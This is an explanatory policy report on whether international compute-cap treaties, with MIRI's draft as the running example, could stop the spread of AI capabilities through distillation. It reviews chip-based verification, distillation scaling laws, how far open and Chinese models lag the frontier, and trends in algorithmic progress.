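# Compute-cap treaties and the spread of distilled AI capabilities

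## What a compute cap restricts and what distillation copies

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total computation that a developer may use to train one AI model. Researchers and advocates have proposed international treaties that would forbid training above such a cap from an agreed date, mostly to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of mental work. The proposals limit computation because the most capable models have so far come out of the largest training runs. In this report, "halt" means both the agreed date and the period after it, and "frontier" means the most capable models in existence at a given time.

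A developer can also get a capable model without a large training run through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model. This requires access to the stronger model but comparatively little hardware, so a small group might do it without anyone noticing. If the largest training runs stop, does it matter that hidden groups can still copy existing models?

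One argument is that a treaty can work despite distillation. A copy gets its abilities from the original, and after a halt nobody is making better originals, so the copiers run out of new abilities to copy. But the models that exist on the day of the halt may already be dangerous enough that copies of them do serious harm, and a copy could surpass its original if its owner keeps training it.

### Training computation as a stand-in for capability

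A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training. For each stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. This arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

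The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns from broad data such as web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but isn't much of an assistant. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour the developer wants, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a good score. Distillation is usually part of post-training too. Running the finished model is called inference, and a cap on training does not restrict it.

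The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty that caps training computation, though ideally a treaty on dangerous AI would limit what models can do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* (November 2025) explains that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. Testing finished models is also unreliable. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements describes capabilities as still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A developer can, however, estimate training computation before the run starts, and an outsider can check the estimate against the chips.

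Training computation is a reasonable proxy for capability among models made by similar methods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, tested this in a mid-2025 survey of the largest models. Many developers don't publish their training computation, so Epoch estimated some of the missing figures from the models' test scores. To check the method, it took models whose computation it knew, withheld one figure at a time, and estimated that figure from the model's scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, for models whose true figures differed by a factor of about fifty. The largest error in the published list was for DeepSeek-v2, whose estimate was almost five times too high. Epoch fitted the relation only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because older methods get less out of each operation, so the test provides little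 evidence about models from different years.

A model can also do better by working longer on each answer, which uses inference compute that a cap on training doesn't limit. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that the top models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens of inference to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models with about ten times as much training compute needed about 111,000. Scores stopped rising past a certain number of tokens, and at any given number the models with more training scored higher. Longer inference therefore allows more capability under a training cap, but it doesn't fully replace training compute. Better training methods probably weaken a cap more, because the same capability takes less training compute each year. MIRI's draft also restricts research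 for this reason.

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out the text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The draft is a convenient running example because it gives specific numbers. It first appeared in November 2025, and the versions MIRI published in 2026 keep the same thresholds.

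| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report, no approval | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of models from before the halt | Ban | More than 73 days |
| Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | More than two years |

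The times are based on chips running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is somewhat optimistic. In the monitored band, the developer hands over the training code and gives inspectors supervised access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve the run in writing, on site, before it begins.

This cap is far below the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about a thousand times the limit. The gap widens with every year of delay, since Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. MIRI deliberately chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right move is to brake.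 The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an arms control precedent for setting limits below what states already have. It required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

MIRI's draft lets people keep using models from before the halt, including those that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and train them further up to the post-training limit. This is partly because developers have already published the weights of many such models, and inspectors can't recover every copy. On the draft's reasoning, a treaty can still stop people from modifying these models heavily. Under these rules, nobody may lawfully build a model like GPT-6 Astra from scratch, but the existing one can stay in use. That makes copying much more attractive to a group that wants such a model and doesn't have one.

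### What inspectors can see

The draft works through hardware because software is hard to police and frontier training needs many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips used in them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. Outsiders can follow the totals without inspection rights. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, which compete with Nvidia's chips, at the computing capacity of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five of the leading developers have.

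Under the draft, every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents has to move into a declared facility, or become one, within 120 days, so that inspectors can check how the chips are used. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Smaller sets may stay where they are as long as their owners don't network them together or use them for forbidden training.

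Some data centres above that line would be hard to find. According to the draft's commentary, those with 100,000 chips should be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably would be too. The commentary describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that the 16-chip limit, equal to one part in 125,000 of that quarter's TPU shipments, probably can't be monitored reliably.

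Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about two thousand years to reach 10²⁷. A hidden cluster of 1,000, which inspectors might not find, could break the treaty by passing 10²⁴ in about twelve days, but it would still need 32 years for a run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra. Enforcement through chips is therefore effective against a repeat of frontier training but weak against anything small.

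### How distillation works

Suppose a group wants a small model that solves school physics problems, and can use a much larger model that already does this well. The larger model is the teacher and the small one is the student. The group sends the teacher 100,000 problems, saves the worked solutions, and trains the student on them. Given a problem and the first part of the teacher's solution, the student assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher wrote more probable. This is the same procedure as pretraining, except that the text comes from a model. After enough training, the student writes solutions much like the teacher's, including for new problems that resemble the old ones.

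A group that distils a model copies the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of prompts it sends. If it sends no chemistry prompts, it shouldn't expect the student to learn much chemistry from the teacher. The group doesn't need the teacher's weights, its training data or its developer's consent. It also doesn't repeat the teacher's pretraining, and the student's own training run can be far smaller.

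A student can also be trained on the teacher's output probabilities. These carry more information than text because they cover every token the teacher could have chosen at each step, say 70 percent for "increases" and 20 percent for "rises", rather than only the one it chose. Anyone who can query the teacher can collect text, but full probabilities usually require the teacher's weights or an interface that returns far more detail than most.

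Either way, the student depends on its accessible teacher, the most capable model that the student's makers already hold or can query, download or steal. This teacher may be much less capable than the strongest models if their developers keep them in-house. A hidden group's prospects during a halt therefore depend on other people's decisions about access as well as on its own chips.

### Two things a treaty might prevent

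Whether hidden copying defeats a treaty depends on what the signatories wanted from it. They might want to prevent models more capable than any that exist, wide access to models as capable as today's, or both. People tend to group these goals together as "stopping dangerous AI", but distillation may well defeat one and not the other.

If a hidden group makes a near-perfect copy of the world's best model, the frontier has not yet moved, but the treaty has failed to control access to frontier capabilities. The original runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. The group can run its copy wherever it likes, without these controls.

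MIRI says its draft is mainly meant to prevent anyone from ever training a superintelligence or another unacceptably dangerous model. It hopes that models only become that dangerous at some level above the best existing ones. On that view, a model slightly better than today's would not be a disaster in itself, and keeping new training below the frontier is a precaution in case MIRI has misjudged that level. Someone worried about job loss would have a stronger reason to freeze the frontier exactly where it is, since even small improvements could put more people out of work.

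The draft treats existing models leniently because of a 2025 judgement that the frontier models of the time weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It says that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments will need controls on inference as well as on training. Models have improved considerably since then, and even in November 2025 MIRI noted that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. For that kind of danger, a faithful copy is as bad as the original, and it matters a great deal how many people have one.

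The two aims are not fully separate. MIRI singles out the ability to do AI research, because restrictions on research would be harder to verify if models with that ability were widespread. A hidden group with a copy of such a model could use it much like a research staff to work on better training methods. Wide access to today's capabilities would then be one way to get a more capable model.

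## Why a halt would limit what distillation can transfer

The argument that a treaty can live with some hidden copying runs as follows:

1. Small models improve largely by learning from larger ones.
2. A student rarely exceeds its teacher across the board.
3. A halt stops anyone from making better teachers.
4. So copies stay at or below the frontier as it stood on the day of the halt.

A version of this argument came up in the comments on Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025). Scher, who works at MIRI, had found that matching an existing model takes far less training compute each year. He suggested distillation as one reason, since developers can use a model that already has a capability to write training data for smaller models. A commenter replied that this would make the finding less alarming for governance, because nobody could have made the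 smaller model until somebody had used more compute to train the model it learned from.

The evidence is mixed on the claims about both small models and their teachers. Whether a halt stops better teachers from appearing depends mostly on what the treaty forbids and whether people comply. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as large training runs. MIRI expects inspectors to enforce the research limits by checking monitored runs against a list of algorithms that predate the agreement. A run that used a newer algorithm would be a violation even if it stayed under the cap.

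Under the draft, the teacher models available to copiers could still improve. The draft permits post-training on old models, which could raise the frontier slightly. A developer could also release a model it had kept in-house before the halt. That wouldn't move the frontier, but it would give a group that copies public models a better teacher. The ceiling in the argument is therefore the best model anyone holds at the halt, which may be well above the best one on sale.

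### How much small models owe to larger ones

Companies that are short of chips today give some idea of how far copying can take a developer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how these companies stay close to rivals with about ten times their compute. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company with less compute could try to develop better algorithms and data than its rivals, reproduce methods they have already invented, or train on their models' outputs.

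Epoch doubts that poorer companies close the gap by inventing better algorithms, because testing new algorithms takes a lot of compute and richer companies can also pay for the best researchers. Copying other people's methods can be quick. Several labs had reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, within months of OpenAI's first one. But richer companies can copy from poorer ones too, and a company that copies a method still needs perhaps three months for a new training run while the leaders move on. Epoch finds distillation the most convincing explanation. It guesses that distilling lets a company get close to the frontier's broad range of abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

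The evidence for "several times" is patchy, as Epoch admits. On MATH, a set of competition problems, models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 matched ordinary models that had used orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the saving was only several-fold. This difference suggests that the saving depends heavily on what the developer wants to copy. Olmo 3, an open model from the nonprofit Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Ai2 made it, so a factor of six is an upper bound on what distillation contributed. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger one only about 56 percent of the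 time.

Epoch thinks that only invention gives a trailing company a real chance of overtaking the frontier, while borrowed methods and distillation mostly help it catch up. A treaty that restricts research would directly limit invention, leaving a hidden group with methods that can bring it to the frontier but do little to help it get further. Catching up would still pose a risk, because a group at the frontier needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead.

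Prices provide some independent evidence. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked what it cost to run models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and some from competition between sellers. To remove both effects, they looked only at open-weight models, which should sell at close to cost because anyone can host them, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. A reduction of about 3× a year remained. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the same estimate as 3.22×, with a wide 90 percent interval from 1.54× to 6.75×.

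Gundlach and colleagues call this remainder algorithmic progress, but note that it could include distillation and better data. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) proposes that distillation explains most of it. He argues that as developers build better large models, they distil them into better small ones, which reach scores that used to require a bigger, more expensive model. Byrnes wrote the post quickly and says he is not remotely an expert. His hypothesis fits the price data, but he did not measure the effect.

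One reader objected that the invention of distillation should cut costs only once. Google's small Gemini 3 Flash presumably improved on the previous Flash by about as much as the large Gemini 3 Pro improved on the previous Pro, so the reader questioned whether distillation provides a continuing gain. Byrnes replied with an example in which Alice distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and Bob distils the better Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. Bob loses more in the compression, but he starts with a better model, so the two distilled models might score the same while Bob's costs much less to run. The reader largely accepted this.

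If a halt had come before Opus 4.5, Bob would have to distil the same teacher as Alice, and at 40 billion parameters he would get a worse model than hers. He could still improve his technique, but he would no longer get cheaper models just because the teachers had improved. The reader's objection that distillation provides a one-time gain is wrong about the past few years, but it would be roughly right under a halt.

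Estimates differ on how much progress would remain without better teacher models. Byrnes puts improvements in the core learning algorithm at less than tenfold in total since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, not counting the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Another commenter thought this far too low and listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Byrnes's main source had not tested. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) credits better data, including distilled data, with much of the measured progress in training efficiency. An early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's BERT language model with about 3 percent of the training compute. But Epoch also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. If those studies are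 right, a good deal of the improvement in small models came from something other than distillation.

### Doubts from people who train models

Distillation is common. According to Nathan Lambert's *The distillation panic* (2026), Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly." But Lambert, who has worked on the Olmo models, thinks people outside the field overrate how much distillation helps the leading Chinese developers.

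Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* (2026), Lambert estimates how much data this involved. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he calculates that the roughly 16 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax come to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The comparable fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Lambert thinks Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make a noticeable difference.

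Lambert still wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor for these companies, because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts at a task. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and a developer can't simply substitute another model's attempts. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, Lambert describes distilled examples mainly as a way to get a model started in a new domain, after which the developer still has much work to do. He expects the examples' share of the final performance to keep falling.

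*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Millidge, 2026) goes further and argues that losing access to American models wouldn't greatly hamper the Chinese labs. Reinforcement learning needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally, or there is nothing to reward, and distilled examples are a cheap way to get there. But DeepSeek trained a version of R1 from a base model without such examples. It was less efficient and "slightly wonky", but it worked. A developer can also sample many answers from its own model and train on the good ones. Human experts can serve as teachers too. American labs pay them to write out solutions, and Millidge sees no reason why Chinese labs couldn't do the same.

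All of these options would survive a halt on new frontier models, so the first premise looks weak for a well-equipped lab. Such a lab would lose a convenient source of data but keep its main method of improvement, unless the treaty restricted that too. The premise is more plausible for a group with a hundred hidden chips. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning would use scarce compute. The group would also need varied tasks and reliable graders, which Millidge considers the real bottleneck, and it is hard to hire experts in several sciences secretly. A teacher's outputs, by contrast, come ready-made. Small groups are the hardest for inspectors to find, but they probably also depend the most on teachers built by others.

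### A formula for what the student learns

Even if small groups depend on their teachers, how close can they get to them? Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts the student's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then take minus the logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of this over all tokens, so lower is better. The formula is

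$$L_S = L_T + H \times W$$

where

$$H = L_T^{-c_0}\,\bigl[1+(q/d_1)^{1/f_1}\bigr]^{-c_1 f_1}$$

$$W = \bigl[A\,N_S^{-\alpha'}+B\,D_S^{-\beta'}\bigr]^{\gamma'}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $L_S$ | The student's loss after distillation |
| $L_T$ | The teacher's loss |
| $N_S$ | The number of parameters in the student |
| $D_S$ | The number of tokens on which the student learns from the teacher |
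| $\widetilde{L}_S$ | The loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens |
| $q$ | The ratio $L_T/\widetilde{L}_S$ |
| $H$ | How hard the teacher is for this student to imitate |
| $W$ | How far the student's size and data hold it back |
| $A, B, \alpha', \beta', \gamma', c_0, c_1, d_1, f_1$ | Positive constants fitted to the experiments |

The product $H \times W$ is the gap between the student and its teacher. The factor $W$ shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens, so a large student with plenty of data ends up close to its teacher. The teacher's size and training data don't appear in the formula because they affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

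The factor $H$ grows as the teacher's loss falls, so a better teacher leaves a wider gap between its loss and the student's. At first the student still benefits, because the teacher improves by more than the gap widens, but eventually the gap widens by more and the student gets worse. In an invented example, a student might reach a loss of 2.5 with a teacher at 2.4, but only 2.55 with a teacher at 2.2, because the gap has grown from 0.1 to 0.35. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. The point at which it begins depends on the ratio $q$, which compares the teacher with what the student could have learned from the text alone. A larger student, or one with more data, can therefore make use of a better teacher.

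The formula always puts the student's loss above the teacher's, because all its constants are positive. This ceiling on the student's performance is partly an assumption, since Busbridge and colleagues chose a formula in which an unlimited student would exactly match its teacher. Some students in their experiments did reach a lower loss than their teachers. The formula predicts losses to within about 1 percent, so it describes the usual result well but leaves room for small exceptions.

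Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training gives a better student than distillation for the same total compute if the developer must train the teacher too and wants only one student. If the teacher already exists, distillation is more efficient up to a compute threshold that rises with the student's size, and ordinary training catches up beyond it. A halt puts hidden groups in the situation that most favors distillation, because someone else has already trained the teacher and the groups have little compute of their own.

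### Whether the best model is the best teacher

These experiments used the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining and measured loss rather than skill. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same limits. A hidden group would more likely fine-tune a finished base model on a teacher's written solutions, and the formula may not hold in that case.

Something like the capacity gap also appears when reasoning is distilled. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better* (2026) reports that, across many teacher-student pairings, neither the teacher's size nor its reasoning ability reliably predicted how much the student improved. Teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. DeepSeek-R1 was often a poor teacher for a student with 3 billion parameters. Lambert has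 also seen open projects struggle to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and he reports that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising one.

*Switch-KD* (2026) gives a small example from models that handle images as well as text. When the teacher grew from 3 to 7 billion parameters, the score of a student with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 64.8 to 65.3 points, while that of a student with 0.5 billion fell from 60.1 to 59.8. Differences this small don't prove much alone, but they are in the direction the formula predicts.

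*ForkLeft* (2026), by contrast, found that students gained more with each increase in teacher strength. Its students were diffusion language models, which can fill in several parts of a text at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. For a student with 8 billion parameters, the average gain rose from 1.50 to 3.22 percentage points when a 30-billion-parameter teacher replaced one with 8 billion, and the trend had not flattened at the strongest teacher. But that teacher was less than four times the student's size, so the result provides little evidence about a small student that learns from a frontier model.

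A student can sometimes learn something useful from a model that isn't better than itself, which is one reason to say "rarely" rather than "never" in the second premise. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed* (2026), students in pretraining gained from teachers of their own size or smaller on practical tasks and on text unlike their training data. On text like their training data, the larger students gained less from smaller teachers, and the largest, with 8 billion parameters, did worse than it would have without them.

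Because of the capacity gap, a group that can only train a small student may gain little from access to the best model, so its copy would end up well below the frontier. That helps a treaty, but the group may do almost as well with an older or smaller teacher whose weights are already public, in which case restricting access to the best models does less to hold it back.

### What small copies lose first

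DeepSeek published a clear if dated illustration in January 2025. It had R1 write out solutions to a large set of problems, and fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch compares the results, in percent of questions answered correctly:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
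| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any one token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student is about a twentieth of its full size. As expected from the second premise, no student beat R1 on any of the three tests.

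The losses vary widely between benchmarks. The smallest student kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH, but only 36 percent on AIME, where the problems are harder, and 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, which also requires some knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would get 25 percent, and the smallest student's raw score isn't far above that. MATH probably makes the small students look better than they are, because R1 scores 97 percent on it, which leaves little room to distinguish good models.

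He, Yen and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of distillation on reasoning and factual recall in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*. They took a 1-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 60 billion tokens of selected text. One version learned only from the text, while others also learned from the probabilities of a teacher model with 1, 7 or 13 billion parameters. The distilled versions got better at reasoning than the version trained on text alone, but worse at recalling facts.

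This seems to happen because the teacher's probabilities are more informative for some tokens than for others. In the middle of a calculation, a good teacher puts nearly all its probability on one next token, and the student gets a clear signal. If the next token is the birthplace of a minor politician, the teacher may spread its probability over dozens of towns. The student then learns to imitate that spread, even though the training text gives the correct town. For the facts with the most spread-out probabilities, distillation roughly halved the strength of the training signal towards the correct answer.

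The student's earlier training makes this worse. Before the experiment began, it had learned 67 percent of the facts the teacher was most certain of, but only 5 percent of those the teacher was least certain of. Most of what it still had to learn was therefore what the teacher was worst at teaching. When He and colleagues distilled into a new model from the start of pretraining, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and recall.

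They also avoided most of the problem by using the teacher only for tokens where its probabilities are concentrated and learning from the text everywhere else. This raised reasoning scores by 61 to 71 percent over ordinary training and kept almost 97 percent of the factual recall. After post-training, the gap in recall disappeared. A skilled group with good text and the teacher's weights could do the same, but for most frontier models it would have to steal the weights.

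A small model has fewer parameters in which to store facts, and no training technique removes that limit. Epoch notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recalled knowledge. It also thinks a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher is unlikely to keep the same broad set of abilities.

Narrow skills are much easier to copy than general ability. Epoch cites a distillation of R1 that took about 4 billion tokens, compared with trillions in a modern pretraining run, and expects far larger compute savings for a developer who wants just a few capabilities. Lambert thinks a lab without its own training pipeline for a skill can get a massive boost from quickly distilling the best model at that skill. The student's owner can partly make up for facts the student lacks by giving it documents to search. The ceiling argument is therefore most convincing for general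 ability. A group that wants one skill may get close to the frontier in it, even if its student is far behind in almost everything else.

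## How long distilled models would stay behind a halted frontier

Even if copies never surpass the models that exist at the halt, they may catch up with them. A trailing developer's lag is the time between the frontier reaching a capability and that developer reaching it. Let $F(t)$ be the level of the frontier at time $t$, and suppose a follower always has the same lag, $L$. The follower's level is then

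$$S(t) = F(t - L)$$

The follower never catches up while the frontier keeps rising. After a halt at time $T$, the frontier stays at $F(T)$. The follower still has to match the gains the frontier made just before the halt, and it reaches $F(T)$ at time $T + L$.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, a follower six months behind trails the frontier by 7 points. If frontier training stopped on 1 January and the follower kept improving at the same pace, it would be 3.5 points behind on 1 April and level on 1 July.

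A halt stops the frontier from advancing, but distilled models can still close the gap. A follower stays "six months behind" only while the leader keeps improving.

The formula holds only if the follower can keep developing models as it did before the halt. A treaty that bound every large developer would stop most of today's followers along with the leaders. The groups still making progress would be hidden ones, and their lag could be much longer than any measured now.

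### How far behind followers are today

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. To get this figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

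"Not significantly better" is a generous test. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year. Four months is therefore at the low end of what these data support. Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their most capable models.

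A lag of this kind measures how long the follower took to match an earlier frontier model. At a halt, the important gap is the one the follower still has to close. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the difference using another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. If a halt had come that week, the developers of GLM-5.2 would still have had nine points to gain, which might well have taken them more than 3.4 months.

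Lags also change over time. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, but the gap has been as short as four months and as long as 14. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the think tank SCSP, gives the gap, read by eye from Epoch's chart, as about 26 ECI points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 5 points behind Claude Fable 5. SCSP cautions against concluding that distillation caused the narrowing, since Chinese engineering also improved. At the frontier's recent pace, 3 points is less than three months of progress and 9 points is almost eight months, so how far behind a follower would be at a halt depends a good deal on when the halt came.

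For particular skills, the lags are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The UK's AI Security Institute found a cyber lag of four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). However, benchmarks may understate the lag. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* says open models keep up well on key benchmarks but can't yet match the best closed models at working robustly as agents in varied situations.

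### Frontier performance on one consumer chip

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming chip that cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

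A more recent forecast is less optimistic about small hardware. In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expected it to take roughly 18 months before one RTX 5090, a gaming chip, could run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was itself at least a few months behind the frontier, so the chip would be close to two years behind.

Both figures are for running a model, which takes far less hardware than training one. The owner of a gaming chip gets near-frontier performance within a year or two because a company with a large cluster trains a small model and publishes it. If companies stopped training and publishing small models after a halt, the owner would have to train one, and these lags would be of very little use for estimating how long that takes.

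### Why a hidden group would need longer

A large lab that trails the frontier mostly has to learn what the leader did and repeat it. With 100,000 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed, it could repeat a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 16 years.

Distillation reduces the work of building a model, but a group still needs chips for it. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites Anthropic's finding that distilling a model at scale through its public interface takes substantial compute. Anthropic also argues that a lack of compute holds Chinese labs back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has an obvious interest in the matter.

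Losing chips would slow a large lab down too. Suppose a lab loses so many chips that it releases a major model once a year instead of every six months. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, the lab's best model would be about three months older on average. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap for Chinese developers at up to nine months. Even with a nine-month lag, they would match a halted frontier nine months after the halt.

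A lag measured during a race may also be a poor guide to what happens when the leader stops. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) asks what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. It separates the capabilities that Chinese labs owe to their own chips, people and data from those they derive from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. A hidden group would rely mostly on other people's models. If its best accessible teacher were an open-weight model 8 points below the frontier, distillation alone would probably leave it at least 8 points short, however long it waited.

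### How fast training gets cheaper

A group without enough chips to match the frontier can wait until doing so takes less computation. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier algorithmic progress is the capability that better methods would add to the best models if their training computation stayed the same. Fast catch-up progress helps a hidden group match the frontier after a halt, but it isn't evidence that the group could surpass it.

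Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress, because researchers need only release dates, test scores and estimates of training computation. To measure frontier progress, they have to estimate what an old method would have achieved with an amount of computation it was never tested with. Catch-up may also be faster, since followers know the capability is possible and can use existing models to help them reach it.

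For some time the usual estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), was that the training computation needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year. That study covered pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes some of the gains from post-training. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the decline. The median decline was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the scores he trusted most was about 60×. His overall estimate was 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

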